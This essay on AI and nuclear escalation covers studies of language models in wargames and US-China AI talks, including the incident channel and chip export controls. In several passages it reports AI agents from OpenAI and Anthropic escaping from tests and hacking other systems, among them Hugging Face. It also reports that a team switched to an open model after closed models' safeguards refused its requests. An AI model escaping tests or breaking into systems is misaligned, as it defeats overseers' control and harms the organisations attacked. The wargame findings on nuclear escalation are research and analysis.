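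Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American doctrine pointed towards destroying the Soviet weapons in Cuba before they were ready. President Kennedy decided against this, partly because he had seen combat and had watched his own officials bungle the Bay of Pigs invasion. An AI adviser trained on that doctrine could have recommended the attack, though this is speculation.

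### Do fewer false alarms make war less likely?

Some people outside the armed forces also think AI could make nuclear forces safer by giving leaders more time to think. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that the extra time could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. However, a speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) says the belief that AI adds to stability is by far the minority view.

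Fewer false alarms would be a benefit, but they would also change how people respond to the next alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system checks for an attack once a day and gives a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, about 97% of alarms would be false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, nearly 80% of alarms would still be false, but officers would see a false one only about every 270 years.

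An officer who had never known the machine to fail would have much less reason than Petrov to doubt it. If officers became more than ten times as likely to act on a false alarm, accidental war would become more likely, even though the machine was more reliable.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* describes periods when a technology works better than its users think, so they would miss some of its benefits. Ideally, officers would trust a warning system as much as its reliability justifies, but they can hardly learn how reliable it is when the attacks it is meant to detect almost never happen.

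### Would leaders have more time or less?

Early Cold War radar could give an American president an hour or more of warning because bombers took so long to cross the Arctic, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less. In 2019, American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin concluded that the United States might need an AI that could order retaliation by itself.

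Daryl Kimball worries that commanders would use the time AI saves to move faster. Something similar happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city would not. The crash shows that machines reacting to one another can act faster than people can respond. Nuclear escalation doesn't yet work this way, because people still make decisions between the steps.

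Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could flood leaders with information during a crisis. Ten minutes gained by faster sensors would help little if the president spent them reading. An experiment could partly settle whether AI would give leaders more or less time to think, but the Federation of American Scientists (2025) found that the assumptions about decision time and stability behind American plans remain untested.

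### Submarines, hackers and data centres

Countries hide missiles in submarines and on trucks so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. If AI could find these missiles in satellite images and sonar recordings, a country might feel pressure to fire its missiles before losing them, and its rival might be tempted to strike first.

Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* points out that this can happen even if leaders are wrong to believe their weapons are vulnerable. The argument assumes that fear of retaliation does much to prevent nuclear war, which scholars dispute. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better targeting among the effects of AI on nuclear forces. But no government has shown publicly that it can track all of a rival's submarines, so the rest of this route is conjecture.

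Hackers could fake an attack on a warning screen, or cut a leader off from the country's forces so that retaliation looked impossible. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that a third party might do this to start a war between its enemies, or a state might do it to disarm its rival. AI agents have become good at breaking into company networks, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But none is publicly known to have broken into a nuclear command system, and such systems are usually separate from the internet. AI could also help defenders look for weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do.

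A government might also sabotage or bomb a rival's AI data centres if its leaders thought the rival was months from a superintelligence that would dominate them permanently. The rival might then retaliate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope this danger can serve as a deterrent. Under their proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Hatz summarises, each country would not try to dominate the others because it knows they could wreck its AI infrastructure.

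The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat would be harder to make clear, because nobody has agreed which training run would justify an attack, while a nuclear explosion is something everyone can recognise. This route is still theoretical, and it would require leaders to take superintelligence much more seriously than most seem to now.

### Language models as national leaders

Most of the experiments have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. An early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models that are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

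Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents.

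Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

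AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats the popular version of Payne's result, that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". In fact, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon at some point in 20 of the 21 games, which is 95% of games. If each side in each game counts separately, the rate is 32 out of 42, or 76%. That is still high, but neither figure is the share of the models' decisions that were nuclear.

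Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game to the other models. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. This suggests that a model that looks safe in a test without a deadline may behave differently in a crisis, though the games with deadlines also had different scenarios.

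### Why do the results differ so much?

A much larger test found less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a country should do in 151 situations, which they varied to make 9,514 questions. They put each question to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

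GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come entirely from the choice of models. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave each player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. But even a 2% chance on each of 16 turns would lead to nuclear use only about 28% of the time, and GPT-5.2 reached 64%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation, while Payne's models had an opponent to beat.

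League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a hint of the same thing. In their games, AI players in a border dispute avoided war when they chose their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the dispute escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

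If they are right, the models are less warlike than the headlines suggest. That is only partly reassuring, because a government that asked an AI for advice in a crisis would normally state its goals.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models may escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the exaggeration. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by changing the training texts.

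The models are also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a crisis question, all five answers agreed 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the countries' policies.

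Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same simple game in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when it was a move in the game. A model whose advice depends on wording, language or chance would be a poor adviser even if its average answer were sensible.

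### What the games say about real governments

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a war. Payne largely agrees. He told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). But he said models already advise human strategists, and he expects them to do so more.

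Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so their studies don't show how often people would choose nuclear war in the same games. Human players do sometimes choose it. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked its players and helped to turn officials against the idea that they could control escalation. League and Dawson add that games push players towards action more than real life does. The wargame format therefore partly explains a high rate of nuclear use.

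*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by AI models in a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed.

A game at George Mason University produced the opposite result. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of America's National Security Council handled a crisis over Taiwan more cautiously than a human one. China backed down after the human council sent aggressive signals, but invaded after the AI council's more cautious response. This was a single exercise, but it suggests that a less aggressive adviser is not always safer.

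Few public experiments test what worries officials most: a human leader taking advice from a machine. In 2026 the National Security Institute tested AI as an opponent in *Playing the Adversary*. NATO defence attachés played five turns of an Arctic crisis against an AI-run Russia, and experts then judged whether the AI had behaved like Moscow. In early 2023 CSIS ran randomised crisis games for players with at least ten years' experience in national security, but varied what they knew about a rival's AI (*Algorithmic Stability*).

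To measure whether people trust AI too much, researchers could give some teams an AI adviser that is occasionally wrong and see how often they follow it. But the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that no simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis.

### Can a machine make a nuclear threat more convincing?

A leader might deliberately hand the launch decision to a computer to make a nuclear threat more believable. A nuclear-armed country may doubt a threat against it, because carrying out the threat would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer has no fear of that destruction unless somebody programs it in. They compare handing over the decision to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, so that the driver can no longer swerve.

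The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons with a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once someone had activated it, sensors monitored Soviet soil for signs of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision. Dead Hand was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate after losing its leaders. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, which is the best argument that some automation could make deterrence more stable.

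Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about the use of automated nuclear launch systems for blackmail. In their experiments' hypothetical scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. In one version humans control the launch, and in the other an AI system fires automatically if it detects a NATO attack.

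| Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people readier to back down? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the British public, 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes; strong opposition to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Yes | Not clearly |
| 117 British MPs, 2024 | No; about 39% expected nuclear use either way | Yes, by about nine points |

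The MPs' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to explain. The theory depends on automated threats being more believable. The MPs didn't find the automated threat more believable, but they were still more willing to give way to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when facing a machine, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. With 117 participants, the result could also be partly due to chance.

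The scenario told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, an advantage a real government would lack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that such a system would be extremely hard to verify, so a state would have a reason to bluff. But they argue that a target might back down even if it thought there was only a reasonable chance the claim was true.

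AI Frontiers' commentary argues that governments are unlikely to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and that attention to this fear distracts from likelier dangers such as arms races and miscalculation. Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders would refuse, but they expect leaders to be most tempted when they are losing a conventional war or fear a strike that would kill the leadership. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how leaders behave when desperate, which a survey of British MPs cannot settle. If both sides automated nuclear launch, neither could back down, and a sensor error could start the war they were trying to avoid.

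### What a ban on autonomous launch would prevent

A ban that governments obeyed would prevent a machine from firing by mistake, or because somebody hacked it, with no person able to refuse. It would also prevent the blackmail that Schwartz and Horowitz describe. They favour a binding agreement for that reason, but admit that it might be impossible to verify. The ban might not deter a government prepared to invade a NATO country, but breaking it would at least have consequences.

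The ban would do nothing about a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983, because a person was already in charge then. It would also permit confident but mistaken advice from an AI, searches for hidden submarines, intrusions into warning networks and attacks on a rival's data centres. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* similarly criticises pledges of human control for leaving out the danger of striking first in a crisis and the pressure to build more weapons.

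Other measures would be more useful against those dangers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants early-warning systems to keep working if their AI fails. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, published by the Arms Control Association, proposes that nuclear powers hold technical talks about automated "firebreaks" and formally promise to keep humans in control. Officers could also practise with false alarms that their AI system marks as real with high confidence, so that they get used to overruling it.

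## What do Xi and other foreign leaders say, and what have US-China talks produced?

China's leader, Xi Jinping, would have to agree to any technical talks about early-warning systems or any formal promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. In public, Xi sounds more willing than President Trump to accept limits on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". He made the same point when he met Trump in Shenzhen eight weeks later, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting.

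### What Xi means by control

When Bernie Sanders talks about human control, he means that people can still stop an AI system. Xi may mean the same thing, but he could also mean control by the Communist Party, since Chinese regulators vet chatbots for their politics as well as their safety.

In April 2025 Xi talked about control in another sense, meaning that no foreign supplier could cut China off. At a Politburo study session on AI, he told the two dozen or so officials at the top of the party to recognise where China lagged and to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so that the country would have an "independent and controllable" system. This fits Kyle Chan's view that China's great national project is making chips without foreign help. Xi also said that AI brings unprecedented risks, and called for laws, early warning and emergency plans to keep it safe. Like Trump's officials,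 he sees no contradiction between fearing AI and wanting more of it.

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies to dominate, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports. (Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner countries, probably because it leaves out China itself.)

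### Sincerity, advantage or chips?

Xi might mean what he says. AI that escaped control would threaten China as much as America, and the Communist Party has its own reason to dislike the idea because it tolerates no rival centre of power. Beijing had also raised the theme earlier, in its 2017 national AI plan and its 2023 rules for chatbots.

Moonshot's plan to offer Kimi K3 as a free download is evidence against this explanation. The model is good at hacking, and a government that put human control first would probably have worried about its release.

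A simpler explanation is that Xi spoke for diplomatic advantage. Roytburg notes that his line closely echoed what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before, and that it lets Beijing look like the responsible party while Trump rejects limits. China gives up nothing by saying it, because the line contains no specific commitment. Xi probably didn't borrow the phrase from those speakers, though, since he and President Biden had affirmed "human control" over nuclear weapons in 2024.

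Xi also wants the United States to loosen its controls on advanced chips, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests in September. According to China's official account of the White House talks, Xi said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which is almost certainly a complaint about export controls. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing hoped to prevent new tariffs and controls.

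However, Xi's support for talks evidently doesn't depend on getting chips first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept export controls out of the September talks on AI incidents. China still agreed to the proposal within a week. In November, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for joint work on AI risks. He may simply be patient about getting chips.

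### Pakistan, Brussels and the Manchester Compact

Some governments worry about being shut out of AI at least as much as about losing control of it. On 23 September the Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked countries to begin with agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check on one another, and after that a global alert system.

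Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control". But Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg takes this as an attack on American chip controls, or on rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones.

Pakistan has a point, because large companies can afford extensive testing more easily than small ones, and a country with few advanced chips depends heavily on models it can download for free. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

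Still, any rule that keeps a dangerous model from terrorists will also keep it from some honest users, so Pakistan's principle, applied strictly, would rule out nearly any limit on open models. The principle does not conflict with Amodei's first step, because a ban on making biological weapons with AI takes no legitimate technology from anyone.

The European Union has binding rules on AI. In May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to weaken and delay parts of them, Axios reported, partly because Europe wants to attract AI start-ups and get access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Since August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps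 that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. Lieu and Moran's Kill Switch Act has a similar problem covering them.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a wider agreement. In a speech on 30 November, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world might be close to the point where AI improves itself without human direction, a fear Greg Casar shares. Britain plans to use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

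The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, and the US has already asked it not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Burnham might still win US agreement by keeping the compact voluntary. Trump has already signed a voluntary accord with six American companies, so he could accept similar wording from the G20, though the compact would then leave American policy unchanged.

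Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Britain can pass a law without any other country's consent, so waiting for international principles could delay it for a long time.

### Three summits and two accounts of each

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each government gave its own account of what they had said about AI.

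| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What was in writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | The two countries will set up a protocol for AI safety | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A Chinese statement about the dialogue |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for incidents | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Both governments' texts, in nearly the same words |
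| Shenzhen, November | Some guardrails, and human involvement in military decisions | The two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control | Xi's general remarks, with nothing on military AI |

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the American account of the Beijing meeting in a television interview during the summit. He said a protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead in AI. Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry spokesman described the countries as "two leading AI powers" and did not say which was ahead.

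The accounts also differed on rare earths. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the White House listed them among its concerns, while China's main account did not name them. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was that the meeting had helped give AI a more practical place in US-China talks.

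The September summit produced more. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said early that month that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden's officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

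Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office on 24 September for about 90 minutes. According to China's account, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). By contrast, he had called safety concerns a hoax earlier that month. The White House had published no account by the next morning, so there was nothing to check the quotation against. Governments also edit what leaders say in such summaries.

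The firmest result of the year's talks is what the two governments then put in writing. Late on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. They differ mainly in one term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. Since the two governments described even this so differently, a spoken agreement about weapons deserves some caution.

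The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. The agreement got less attention than the AI channel but may do more to prevent a war.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not specify the guardrails or define superintelligence. At the Asia-Pacific summit the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's English-language account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between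 the countries, which is broader and vaguer than an agreement on AI.

### Did they agree on military AI?

Back in Washington on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence, he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later described the agreement as a rule that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These quotations are from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

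These versions would have different effects. A drone could not choose its own target if a human had to take part in any military decision that AI makes, but if a human were required only for launching a major operation, a general could order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to pick their targets for the rest of the war. Bessent was speaking off the cuff and may not have intended the difference, but a treaty lawyer would have to settle it first.

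"Involved" is also a weak requirement, because an officer who has ten minutes to approve a machine's list of 500 targets is involved in every strike, even with only 1.2 seconds for each. The Pentagon's directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the United States gave up little by agreeing.

Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's published remarks about human control are consistent with it but don't mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for the agreement is therefore Bessent's word. He was listing the achievements of a trip he had just taken, and he runs the Treasury, which has no control over weapons. I think something like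 this was probably said, because it is close to what both countries already say. It is much harder to know whether Xi regards it as a promise.

The 2024 pledge by Biden and Xi covered only nuclear weapons, but each government published it, so neither can easily deny it. Bessent's version is broader, since it would presumably cover conventional war as well as a nuclear strike, which is clearly a major military action. But the evidence for it is much weaker. Trump and Xi could fairly easily fix that by publishing a one-sentence joint statement when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

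### How the incident channel might work

If agents built by an American company escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese engineers would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably blame the American government. With a channel in place, American officials could tell the Chinese government that it was an accident and explain how to stop the agents. China could do the same if a Chinese model attacked an American bank.

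Bessent said he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, while the September texts say only "incidents". According to the paraphrase in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that either country could use the channel to report serious incidents "involving its models". That would cover the US reporting an escaped American AI agent, but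 possibly not China reporting that terrorists were using an American model. The paraphrase also doesn't establish that either country must report incidents.

Governments solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The Soviet Union had been slow to tell its neighbours about the radiation, so governments agreed on a convention that sets out which nuclear accidents a country must report and what information it must give. An AI version would be harder to write because software has no equivalent of a radiation reading, but negotiators could start with an easy case, such as an AI agent that hacks into a power grid or a hospital in the other country.

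A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, so the channel would work much better if American law required companies to report them quickly.

The other side also has to answer and believe the message. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also use the channel to blame it on an escaped agent. A convincing warning would therefore need technical evidence, such as the agents' logs, which companies and spies would be reluctant to hand over.

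Bessent expects the dialogue to go beyond emergencies. In the same speech, he said the two sides would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could be more useful than the channel because it might prevent some incidents. But sharing a good test for hacking or weapons skills also reveals to a rival what the best models can do.

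### Why Trump and his officials sound so different

On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The next day the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the United States is committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. If that is the administration's position, the talks don't contradict Trump's speech at the UN.

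Bessent says the United States can talk to China because it leads. Chinese state media and commentators claim that Washington asked for talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Bessent's account is more convincing, since American models are about eight months ahead, but that lead doesn't explain why he wanted talks. He probably wanted them because of the summer's break-ins.

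Roytburg's less flattering reading is that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. Trump has told voters that beating China is what matters. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said in Ireland in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). With that message, he has little to gain from publicizing safety talks with China, whatever he thinks of them.

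Trump and his officials differ less than it sounds, because nothing they have announced with China limits what an American company may build. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and they expect to compare their tests. Trump had some basis for claiming that China shared his position, because Xi asked for human control in general terms, and the published accounts of their meetings do not show him proposing a specific limit on AI development.

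Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". An agreement to limit the size of training runs, for example, would force Trump to choose between his public position and his officials' diplomacy, but Xi has so far not forced that choice.

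## Has US policy on chips and data centres matched the talk of a race?

The US can limit the chips that China buys without Xi's agreement, and it has restricted sales since 2022. Most politicians who talk about a race say that China must not have the best chips. But between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved sales of almost 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies. Few had reached China by the summer, mainly because the Chinese government was slow to let them in.

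### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets performance thresholds for chips, and companies need a licence to sell chips above them to China or certain other countries. The bureau also announces how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" it may well approve them. An administration can therefore allow more exports without changing which chips need a licence.

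The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400.

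A Chinese company can also get computing power by buying chips through another country or renting them in a data centre abroad. The United States therefore requires licences for sales to some third countries and, since November 2026, for chips that a data centre will rent to Chinese companies on a large scale. It claims authority over chips from Taiwanese factories because the factories use American designs and tools.

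### What each decision implied about the race

In October 2022, Biden's officials restricted chips that reached the 4,800 threshold for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia kept selling in China by slowing its chips' connections. A year later, officials replaced the connection-speed test with one for processing power per unit of chip area, so that nobody could get round the rule with several smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is slow at training new models but good at running finished ones because it has fast memory. Both sets of controls make most sense if the race is about who can train the best model.

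Biden's last big rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system and controlled some model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its drafters were willing to limit computing power even in friendly countries to keep it from reaching China. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, Trump's officials said they would not enforce it. That decision fits David Sacks's view that America wins when most of the world uses American technology.

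The decisions on Nvidia's H20 chip are harder to explain. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but the payment did nothing to reduce any danger the chips posed to national security. American officials connected the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which suggests that they saw part of the US lead in computing as something they could trade.

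On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a 25% share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects its share as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. An H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of an H20. Trump still excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. His decision is consistent with the race argument if a lead of one chip generation is enough, or if market share matters more than China's access to computing power.

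### The case for denying China chips

Six days before Trump's announcement, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave senators a detailed case for refusing. He argued that China has plenty of electricity and engineers and lags seriously only in chips. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers were probably making about a hundred times as many of them.

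Chhabra did not think China would stay dependent on American suppliers. Beijing's "dual circulation" strategy aims to make China self-sufficient while other countries come to rely on Chinese goods. He argued that American chips would therefore supply Chinese companies until they could make enough of their own, and that those companies would then compete with American ones around the world. He said this had happened with 5G telecoms equipment. He asked the administration to resist pressure to export H200-class chips, and compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization.

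Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself, so it has commercial reasons to want fewer of them to go to China. Brian Mast objects mainly on military grounds.

### The case for selling them

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

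The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China depends on software. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips on a platform called CUDA, and switching means rewriting and retesting much of their work. Chinese developers have little reason to switch while they can buy from Nvidia, so Huawei loses both the sales and the feedback it needs to improve. Without access to Nvidia, they would have to help make Huawei's chips work. The sales also fund Nvidia's research, and American labs keep their advantage because only they get the newest chips. In a crisis, Washington could use the threat of withholding chips as leverage.

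Chan's testimony to Congress in April 2026 partly supports this. He said the controls had pushed Chinese labs to work with Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, and to build a closed system without American technology. But he said Huawei's latest chips are more compatible with CUDA, so Chinese developers can switch to them more easily. The threat to withhold chips will also be less effective once China can make enough of its own.

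### Approved, but not shipped

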